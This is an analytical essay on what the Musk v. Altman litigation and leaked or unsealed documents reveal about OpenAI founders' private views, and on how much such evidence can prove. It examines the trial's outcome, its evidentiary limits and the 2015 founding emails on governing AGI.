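# What Lawsuits and Leaks Reveal About AI Founders' Private Views

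## The lawsuits and leaks that made private messages public

Since 2024, lawsuits and leaks have made public a large number of private emails, text messages and internal memos by the people who founded and run the leading AI companies, along with a diary and sworn testimony. Most of this material concerns OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The richest source is *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company's leaders of betraying its charitable mission.

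Much of this writing is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans across most intellectual work. The founders rarely defined it more precisely, but they had strong opinions about who should control it, how fast to build it and which rivals to beat. They also spoke publicly about these questions, so readers can now compare their private and public statements. It is harder to judge how much a private email proves, because lawyers and leakers chose most of the private material the public can read.

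### The people

Eight names recur.

- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and is its chief executive.
- Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars, left its board in February 2018 and in 2023 started a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.
- Greg Brockman is a co-founder of OpenAI and its president.
- Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024.
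- Shivon Zilis is a former member of OpenAI's board and has four children with Musk.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and still leads it.
- Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019.
- Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

### What kind of organisation OpenAI was

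OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners. Michigan Public (2026) recounts that the founders chose this form because they all worried about what could follow if any one person or for-profit company controlled AI. By 2017 they had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 as a capped-profit company, an unusual structure in which the nonprofit had control and investors could earn only up to a set limit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but they need not put it first. After the change, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft held 27 percent.

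Those percentages describe a cap table, the list of who owns what share of a company. A nonprofit has no cap table, so the founders had no shares to fight over until they began planning a for-profit company.

### How private words get out

The first route is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The documents go to the other side's lawyers, not to the public, often under a court order that keeps them confidential. A message becomes public when someone files it with the court as an exhibit, a document offered as evidence. If it was filed under seal, meaning confidentially, a judge must first unseal it. A trial speeds this up because reporters can normally see whatever the lawyers show the jury in open court.

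Lawsuits also produce depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial and a court reporter takes down every word. A deposition differs from an old email because the witness is describing events years later, to an opponent's lawyer, with their own lawyer in the room.

A company can also publish its own emails. It doesn't need a court's approval, and it chooses which messages to release. OpenAI did this twice in 2024, both times in response to Musk.

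A leak occurs when someone releases an internal document without its owner's permission and outside any court process. No one vouches for a leaked memo under oath, and no opposing lawyer can produce the reply to it, but a leak can make a message public within days of being written, while litigation might take years.

### *Musk v. Altman*, from the first suit to the trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 29 February 2024. On 5 March, before discovery, OpenAI published a handful of its old emails with Musk on its website to support its claim that he had known about and backed the plan for a for-profit business.

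Musk sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024, and the case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California. In November his lawyers filed an expanded complaint. Emails among the founders also entered the court file as exhibits that month, including some that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI responded with a second release of correspondence on 13 December. By the end of 2024, the public had two selections from the same correspondence, each made by one side of the lawsuit.

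Procedure took up much of 2025. OpenAI countersued in April, and Gonzalez Rogers allowed the countersuit to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. By then, Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and the board had rejected the offer. The judge planned a trial for March 2026 on the for-profit question and put Musk's antitrust claims on hold, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. Meanwhile, the lawyers gathered documents and took depositions. A great deal of that material was unsealed at once in January 2026, including extracts from Brockman's diary.

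The trial slipped to the end of April. On 24 April the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims. Two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained for trial, Fortune (2026) reported. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI's leaders had used money given for a charitable purpose for something else. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that they had unfairly profited from it. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

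Jury selection was on 27 April 2026 in Oakland. Musk began testifying the next day, and the trial exhibits came out in batches from 29 April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides submitted hundreds of pieces of evidence over three weeks.

Musk told the court that Altman "stole a charity". According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI and Altman replied that nobody had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company. The judge largely kept existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, out of the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss on the stand, she answered that the subject was outside the trial's scope. The lawyers therefore probably had little reason to pick exhibits for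 what they revealed about safety, but they had good reason to pick ones about money, promises and control.

### What the court decided

On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late.

Each kind of claim has a statute of limitations, a legal time limit for bringing it. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the limits here as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from the federal filing on 5 August 2024, those limits reach August 2021 and August 2022. Musk argued that he did not grasp the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI countered that he should have known far sooner because he had been so close to its early workings. The old emails therefore served at trial as evidence of what Musk knew and when, as well as of what the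 founders had promised each other.

The first question on the jury form for each claim was whether it had been filed too late. If it had, the jurors were instructed to skip the remaining questions, and they did so for both claims. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether anyone had unjustly enriched themselves, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal review of the case. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped.

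The jury was also only advisory, so its answer did not bind Gonzalez Rogers. She had limited it to that role before the trial and split the case into a liability stage and, if necessary, a later remedies stage, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). She adopted the jurors' answer as the court's own finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She told the courtroom that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", as quoted by DW. The claim against Microsoft also failed, Fortune (2026) reported.

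Musk therefore got none of what he had asked for. He had sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust (some coverage said $134 billion), Altman's removal, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

Both sides then claimed more than the verdict supports. Musk called it a ruling on a "calendar technicality" and wrote that no one who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, so the verdict neither establishes the theft he alleges nor clears OpenAI of it. The jurors did not rule on his motives either. But "technicality" understates their finding, because they decided a disputed question of fact about what Musk knew, on evidence the judge thought strong.

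The verdict is almost no help in determining whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission, because no judge or jury has said what the founding emails show as a whole.

### The claims still open and the appeal

The trial dealt with only part of the lawsuit. Musk and xAI still have claims under federal and California antitrust and competition law, as well as false advertising claims, according to Mondaq's review. They mainly argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals such as xAI. They say OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding competitors, licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft, and got its computing power exclusively from Microsoft.

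Gonzalez Rogers has sounded doubtful about the remaining claims. One thing she took from the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", Swift (2026) of the legal news service MLex reported on the day of the verdict. In an order of 10 June, she cited "fierce competition" in AI as a reason to question the remaining claims. She thought neither side had yet argued the point properly, so she asked for new briefs instead of throwing the claims out.

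OpenAI has its own claims against Musk and xAI for unfair competition and interfering with its business prospects. Musk and xAI denied the main allegations in a formal answer on 10 August.

NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that on 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge in Alabama, as mediator and ordered both sides to send people with full authority to settle. Proctor will mediate every claim that has no final judgment yet. If the talks fail, he will become a special master, an official who helps the judge manage the case, mainly the antitrust part.

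Musk announced within hours of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally has to wait to appeal until the trial judge has finished with the whole case, but Rule 54(b) of the federal rules of civil procedure lets the judge enter final judgment on some of the claims early if she finds "no just reason for delay". Musk's lawyers asked for that on 19 May. When Mondaq's review came out, some time after 10 August, Gonzalez Rogers had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. As late as 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

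If the appeal goes forward, the jury's unanimity may matter little. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a Northwestern law professor who studies juries, as saying that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision.

Two other disputes between the same camps are easy to confuse with this one. In July, xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit over the dismissal of a separate trade-secret suit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In Texas, Musk's companies are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Apple, originally a co-defendant, settled on undisclosed terms and left that case in September 2026. A jury trial against OpenAI alone is due to start in Fort Worth on 15 March 2027, unless the judge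 grants OpenAI's request to decide the claims without a jury trial.

### Other cases and leaks

*Musk v. Altman* mostly documents OpenAI, while other companies' private reasoning has come out through other lawsuits and leaks. *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's search business, revealed internal messages from Google and from Microsoft, a competitor that had to supply evidence. The cases against Meta, including a copyright suit by book authors over the text the company used to train its models, revealed its executives' and engineers' discussions of AI. The remaining documents are staff memos leaked from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tend to be the most recent, and executives wrote them for employees while the rivalry they describe was still going on.

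## What emails, diaries, depositions and leaks can prove

How much a private document proves depends on who wrote it, who was meant to read it, what the writer stood to gain, and who chose to release it. The main kinds of document in this record differ on all four.

| Document | Writer and readers | What the writer wants | Who makes it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | One person, writing for himself | To think, vent or remember | Usually the opponent in a lawsuit |
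| Negotiating email | A person writing to someone whose money or consent he needs | A deal on good terms | Either side in a lawsuit, or a company on its own website |
| Deposition | A witness answering lawyers' questions under oath | To avoid both perjury and a damaging admission | Lawyers who file parts of the transcript |
| Memo to staff | An executive writing to hundreds or thousands of employees | Loyalty, confidence and effort | An employee who leaks it, often for unknown reasons |

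What people write can depend heavily on who they expect to read it. On New Year's Day 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it's an honor to work alongside you", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Eight weeks earlier he had written in his diary that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to one of Musk's court filings, includes that entry. Both lines may be sincere, since people can feel grateful to someone they want gone. OpenAI adds that the founders decided against removing Musk. Still, anyone who had only the email would misjudge what Brockman wanted.

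People write diaries in passing moods, and an entry is better evidence of what its writer was considering than of what a company decided. Brockman also used his diary to take notes on what others told him, so a line quoted from it may be Musk's opinion as Brockman remembered it. When OpenAI published extracts, it coloured Musk's remarks purple to separate them from Brockman's own thoughts.

In a negotiating email, the passages that would please the recipient deserve the most distrust. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, about who would control a for-profit OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they were happy to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable". They needed his money, so the offer is weak evidence of what they would have accepted. They also admitted that they had let the hope of a financial return within two or three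 years drive their decisions. That admission was embarrassing, which makes it more believable, although admitting a fault can also be a way to win trust.

Witnesses in a deposition testify under oath, but the questioner picks the subject and often the words. Lawyers for Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft and Sutskever took part in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* on 1 October 2025. Musk's lawyer said that Sutskever had placed two screenshots in a memo, and added "correct?" Sutskever answered "Yes." His answer is good evidence about the screenshots but poor evidence of how he would have described the memo if someone had asked him an open question.

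Trial testimony is similar, except that the witness is also trying to persuade a jury. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) announced live audio from 4 May, so outsiders could listen to some of the testimony. Musk testified for three days the week before, and the public depends on transcripts and reporters for those days.

An executive who writes to thousands of employees has to expect a leak, so a staff memo is closer to a public statement than a diary is. It can show what leaders wanted their staff to believe, but it can rarely show on its own whether the leaders believed it themselves.

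### How a lawsuit selects documents

Lawyers ask for documents that bear on their legal claims. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) included claims of breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act loyally on someone else's behalf), self-dealing and racketeering. So a subject such as safety may be rare in the exhibits only because it didn't bear on the claims.

Each side then publishes the parts that help it. Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The phrase comes from Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published at greater length in January 2026. In the notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company.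 The lawyers' short quotation leaves out that Musk was discussing how to move away from a pure nonprofit.

But OpenAI's commentary on the longer passage is also slanted. It credits Sutskever, "not Elon", with suggesting that the for-profit should be connected to the mission. In the notes, before Sutskever mentions the mission, Musk says that the new entity should be essentially philanthropic and that keeping the "moral high ground" is "absolutely vital". Musk also wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form. Both sides quoted real words, but neither summarized the call fairly. OpenAI also shortened some of the longer extracts it published that day, marking a gap with "[...]". The two sides still dispute the context of other diary entries.

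A publisher's heading can mislead even when the whole email is printed beneath it. In December 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI quoted the line in its first release of emails, in March 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the emails showed Musk endorsing the company's fundraising. Nine months later OpenAI (2024) printed the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, under a heading that he "told us to raise" the billions. But in the full email Musk puts OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%", compares OpenAI to a rocket company he considers hopelessly behind his own, and ends by hoping he is wrong, so he was predicting failure more than giving advice. The email does support a narrower point that matters to OpenAI's case, that Musk thought several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

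Chance also affects what evidence comes out at trial. During Musk's cross-examination on 30 April, his lawyers failed to object to a document. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that this allowed wide-ranging evidence about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI's nonprofit arm. His side had good reason to keep that evidence out.

### What redactions hide

OpenAI's December 2024 page has many redactions (passages blacked out before release), and some run for several lines. In Brockman's long email of January 2018, for example, a redaction covers the text between his hiring plan and his argument that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". A reader can't tell whether it hides a trade secret, a private remark or something awkward for OpenAI.

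Later releases have filled in a few of the redactions. In the copy of a December 2018 email on OpenAI's page, Musk laments that humanity's future is in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out. The trial copy, available from Tech Emails, an archive of technology companies' internal documents, shows the name as "Demis", meaning Hassabis.

The second case matters more. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that making AI open source would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The copy that circulated from the 2024 court files hid the sender. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes the email with the sender's name, which is again Hassabis. As head of the leading rival laboratory, he knew the subject well and also had a competitive interest in what OpenAI gave away. Readers of the redacted copy could have taken the email for a warning from a concerned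 acquaintance. His argument is no better or worse because of who he was, but readers can now weigh another possible motive.

### What the rules let in and keep out

US courts generally bar hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers as proof that its content is true. The federal rules of evidence make an exception for a party's own statements when the opponent uses them against that party. Under this exception, Brockman's private journal could reach the jury, and OpenAI's lawyers could use Musk's emails against him. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* recounts that Brockman's journal entries became exhibits over two days of the trial. A party can't use this exception to bring in its own helpful statements, so each side has a strong reason to search the other's writing for the most damaging statements.

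The rules of evidence largely exclude what parties say in settlement talks, so that they can bargain without creating evidence against themselves. Gonzalez Rogers excluded messages that Musk and Brockman exchanged two days before jury selection, according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. The jury never saw the messages, but they became public through a court filing during the trial.

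Another problem is that a company may have to produce confidential business documents that its competitors would want to see. In *Pretrial Order No 1* (2026), issued on 16 March, the court gave the parties guidance for negotiating how to handle Microsoft's proprietary documents and told them to report back. Some of what the public sees therefore depends on negotiations between lawyers before any witness testifies.

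### One email in two wordings

Copies of a document can differ even when both sides have published it. Sutskever sent the email about control, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", at 2:08 pm on 20 September 2017. Near the start, he writes that he and Brockman had realised their mistake the day before, while considering whether to commit to Musk's terms.

In the court copy, as transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they were considering "our final commitment given the non-solicit agreement". On OpenAI's page, the phrase is "our final commitment (even the non-solicit agreement)". A non-solicit agreement is a promise not to recruit a company's people after leaving it.

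If the word is "given", the agreement affects the decision. Sutskever and Brockman had to be sure before they committed, because they could not take their colleagues with them if they later left. This fits a later passage in which they reject Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their "greatest power". If the word is "even", the agreement is one more thing they had been ready to sign, perhaps the most demanding. This also fits the email, because they go on to list everything they would give up to work with Musk. "Given" could also suggest that the agreement was already settled, whereas "even" implies that it was still on offer.

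Other evidence helps only a little. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that Musk asked the two men to sign a non-solicit in early October 2017 and that they never agreed. If so, they had probably not signed one in September. But that request was part of a later proposal, to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the account comes from a party to the lawsuit. "Given" could also refer to an agreement that had only been proposed.

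OpenAI's page gives the same time, 2:17 pm on 20 September, for Musk's two replies and Altman's reply. In the court copy, Musk replied at 2:17 pm and 3:08 pm, and Altman wrote at 9:17 the next morning. Three emails from two people are unlikely to have gone out in the same minute, so someone probably copied one header onto all three when preparing the page. The page also has a text message about Musk's equity in two slightly different forms a few lines apart, "moot point on having majority" and "moot point of having majority", which is another sign of retyping.

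The timing affects how Altman comes across. On OpenAI's page, he seems to write "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" just as Musk threatens to stop funding anything except a nonprofit, but in the court copy he had a night to think before replying.

To check the wording, a reader can start with the trial copy, which The Verge lists as Exhibit 158, with Musk's first reply as Exhibit 157. The reader would need to open the exhibit itself because The Verge's summary leaves out the disputed sentence. The email went to several people, so the parties could check more reliably by comparing the original electronic files from two mailboxes. They might find that OpenAI used an earlier draft.

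For now, the court copy is safer to quote. OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to object if Musk's side had altered an exhibit, and OpenAI's page has visible copying errors. Those errors make a mistake in the sentence that differs more likely but don't prove one, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to change it on purpose. The email's argument about control is the same in both versions, so the difference matters only for claims about the non-solicit agreement itself.

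### What never reached the record

The founders took some of their most important conversations off email. In July 2017 Sutskever described computer chips that could put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors if it had exclusive access to them. He wrote that he had an idea for how to arrange this, "best to discuss on a call". Later that month Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he had a "tentative game plan" for changing OpenAI's course and suggested they talk at the weekend. In December 2018 Altman offered to tell Musk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

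People may prefer a conversation for innocent reasons, such as saving time or keeping a company's fundraising plans out of writing. But the gaps this leaves in the record follow a pattern. These examples concern money, hardware and OpenAI's direction, which are among the subjects an outsider would most like to read about.

Notes fill some of the gaps. Brockman took notes of calls, and in August 2017 Zilis sent Musk a summary of her conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Each is one person's version of what others said. Memories recorded during a lawsuit are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's December 2024 page recounts a call in which Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it includes no notes or message from the time to support this. He may well have said it, but the claim rests on what his opponents said seven years later.

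Some messaging apps can erase messages automatically, and erased messages can't be handed over. So the lack of a document is weak evidence that a conversation never took place.

### How to compare private and public statements

A fair comparison between what someone said in private and in public has to meet four conditions.

- The speaker is the same. A summary by Zilis is not a statement by Musk, and a company's blog post is not automatically the view of its chief executive.
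- The question is the same. Whether OpenAI needed a for-profit arm is a different question from whether its nonprofit should survive.
- The statements are close in time, ideally within a few months, with no major event in between that would give the speaker a reason to change his mind.
- The reader has read the whole passage on both sides, including the message it answers where that survives.

A pair of statements that meets all four conditions is a match, an omission or a contradiction. In a match, the speaker gives substantially the same answer in both places. In an omission, the public statement is true but leaves out something from the private one that would have changed how listeners understood it. In a contradiction, the two statements can't both have been the speaker's honest view at the time.

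Omissions are the hardest to judge, because everyone leaves things out and companies have ordinary reasons for keeping plans confidential. An omission is significant only if the missing point mattered to the speaker's reasoning. A contradiction between public and private statements isn't necessarily a lie, since people speak loosely. The private statement may also be the insincere one, especially if the speaker was writing to someone whose money he needed.

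Many apparent contradictions between founders' statements don't prove concealment. In 2017 Musk was willing to move OpenAI beyond the nonprofit form, and in 2026 he testified that its leaders stole a charity. Almost nine years separate the two statements, and they address different questions, since in 2017 he was discussing a company he expected to control, with the nonprofit still in existence. The statements may be evidence that he changed his mind, or that he objected to losing control more than to profit, but they can't show that he was hiding his real view in either year.

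## The founding emails of 2015 and the first plans to govern AGI

The founders' correspondence begins on 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI existed. Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), which funds and coaches start-ups. That evening he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the researchers would get start-up-style pay if it worked. He added that they would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours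 later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

Critics of OpenAI often cite this email. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees opposing the company's restructuring, reprints it to show that the founders wanted to keep profit-seekers from controlling AGI. That reading is plausible, but Altman gave no reason for ruling out Google, and six months later the founders were still arguing about whether to form a nonprofit at all.

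### Five people and a foundation

By 24 June Altman had a plan, which The Verge lists as Exhibit 5. The lab's mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Microsoft's Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

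All five were technology entrepreneurs. Altman didn't explain how they would settle a disagreement, who could replace them, or whether they would consult anyone else before deciding what was good for the world. He was more careful about conflicts of interest inside the lab. He wanted to pay researchers partly in YC shares, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built, and he thought that whoever ran the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board".

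In the same email, Altman suggested waiting until the lab was under way to release a public letter he was planning that called for AI regulation. He could then introduce it with a message such as "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot" about the limits the world needs. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter, and he expected more people to support it once it was out. The email is consistent with two motives for waiting. Altman may have thought a call for rules would be more persuasive from someone the rules would bind, or he may have wanted the lab to exist before he renewed his call for limits on labs.

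### The "second key" and the consent clause

In October Altman emailed Musk to ask for money and to propose a Safety Board, which he described as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The image comes from systems, such as missile launch controls, that work only when two people each turn a key. Altman and Musk would be the board's first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction".

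On 20 November Altman sent a different version. The lab, now called YC AI, would be a Delaware nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board, and the board would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

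The October plan seems to have required two approvals for a release, one from the people running the lab and one from a separate Safety Board. Under the November plan, the board of directors would both govern the lab and approve its releases, so no separate body had to agree. Sutskever, who was to direct the research, would sit on that board, despite Altman's earlier doubt about giving the head of the team a seat. Both rules applied only to releases, so neither would have stopped the lab from building a dangerous system and keeping it, or from losing control of one during testing.

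OpenAI seems to have adopted neither. Its eleven-page bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, do not establish a Safety Board or a consent rule for dangerous technology. They give the president day-to-day control of the business, subject to the board, so a release needed a vote only if the directors demanded one. In August 2017, OpenAI filed the same text along with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry, which asked for current bylaws. This suggests that OpenAI had not added such a rule in the meantime.

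The bylaws let the board set up committees by resolution, so the directors could still have created a safety committee without changing them, and the employment contracts might have contained the consent clause on their own. But on an early web page that listed Musk among its sponsors, OpenAI wrote that "in the long term" it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. OpenAI would have had little reason to describe this as a future project if it already had a working consent rule.

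OpenAI kept only some of the other parts of the June plan. The registration form names three directors, Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, so any two could decide any question. Clark was also president, so the head of the organisation did sit on the board. The form does not list Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz. Foundation ownership survived, at least at first. In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authority that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

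The closest later equivalent came when OpenAI restructured in 2025. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), it accepted that the directors of its for-profit company may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

### Musk's case for an independent nonprofit

Musk disliked the November structure for other reasons. In his reply the same day, he wrote that the lab should be independent of YC but have its support, and that combining a nonprofit salary with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. He didn't say whether the company or the nonprofit would own the technology, or which would control the other.

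In another November email, Exhibit 12 at the trial, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under the US tax code, with a "crystal clear focus" on bringing about strong AI and distributing it widely. It could aim to earn more than it spent, but any surplus would go into its cash reserves, not to owners. His first idea for a name was "Freemind", which he chose as the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's plan for a single controlling AI. He said he would give the lab as much time as was useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla, because if he believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief".

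Musk wrote this after what he called a great call with Brockman. Brockman thanked him on 22 November for a call earlier that day, so this email probably came after the one about a C corp. If so, Musk preferred an ordinary company for only a few days before arguing at length for a charity. OpenAI's December 2024 page correctly used the C corp email to show that Musk "questioned" the nonprofit, but its entry for November 2015 leaves out this one, in which he made a fuller case for a nonprofit than Altman had. The emails support neither OpenAI's portrayal of Musk as wanting a business from the start nor the idea that a nonprofit was always a matter of principle for him.

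### The inevitability argument

Altman's reasoning on 25 May takes only a few lines, but it was the original case for OpenAI. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. It matters a great deal who develops it first.
3. Without a new competitor, Google will probably be first.
4. A new lab could beat Google, and the world would be safer if it tried.

The conclusion is that Altman and Musk should start one. Altman stated the first premise outright and left the others mostly implied.

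The emails contain no evidence for the first premise. Neither man discussed treaties, licences or limits on computing power, and Musk didn't ask why Altman was so sure. Altman had come closer to giving reasons a few months earlier in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He wrote that it was extremely hard to believe that superhuman machine intelligence, his term for AI far beyond human ability, wasn't very likely to arrive at some point. But even if such AI is very likely to arrive if everyone carries on as before, it could still be possible to stop.

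Altman's follow-up post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, contains material for the opposite case. He thought a group of very smart people with a lot of resources, probably involving American companies, was a more likely builder than a lone inventor, and that most investors and large companies would obey the law. He added that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before when it carried a risk of mass death, citing SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium. A technology that only a few rich, law-abiding companies can build is much easier to regulate or delay than one that anybody can build in a garage. Altman did want every government to regulate, and a country that refused would weaken the effort. That political obstacle is real, but nobody discusses in the emails whether it could be overcome.

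Even so, the fourth premise matters most, because someone can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion. AI may be unstoppable and Google may be the wrong company to build it, but a second serious competitor could make Google hurry and leave everyone less time to work on safety. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI itself warned of a race without time for adequate precautions and promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI before it did.

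In the 2015 emails, the founders based their claim that the lab would make the world safer on their good intentions, its nonprofit form and the safeguards. Only the safeguards would have bound the founders themselves in a dangerous case, and OpenAI's bylaws did not include them.

Altman also believed, and said publicly, that power over AI would be safer in many hands, an argument that doesn't depend on the founders' virtue. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes him as saying that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would have nothing to counteract it. The essay objects that this treats superhuman AI as a tool somebody uses, "as if it were a microwave". Spreading AIs widely may protect against a tyrant if people can control them, but if nobody yet knows how, more builders means more chances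 of an accident. Altman's June plan also fit his argument poorly, since five people would control the first general AI before anyone distributed it.

### What the public read in 2015

Altman's public statements about the danger of AI and the need for regulation match his private ones. In the first post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which is more alarming than anything he wrote to Musk in these emails. He explained that an AI could kill everyone without being evil, by pursuing some other goal with resources that people need. The second post called for regulation, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on it on 6 March, eleven weeks before the first email.

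But the rules he proposed for his own lab dealt only with release and included none of the development precautions he recommended in the blog post. There, he wanted regulators to observe companies' progress and require precautions such as cutting computers off from all networks, having a human intervene at every round of a program's self-improvement, and having outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these would stop anything except accidental errors, but thought them worth trying.

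The launch post of 11 December was milder than either. Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of its opening three days earlier, and Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In the final text, published under the names of Brockman, Sutskever and the team, OpenAI (2015) conceded that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". It promised a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", encouraged researchers to publish, and offered to share any patents with the world. The post didn't mention Google, regulation, a Safety Board or any rule for withholding dangerous work. The last omission mattered because Altman had planned such a rule three weeks before, so readers who saw only the post would have expected more openness than he intended. Within a month, Sutskever privately defended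 a later retreat from openness.

The word "safely" in the post did hint at the exception. Conn (2015) reproduced the text on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In that copy, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website still has the 2015 date but ends the phrase at "as possible". OpenAI most likely edited the post later, though the copy sent to the press may have differed from the web page from the start. The two December drafts didn't have "safely" there either, so someone added it in the last three days before the launch.

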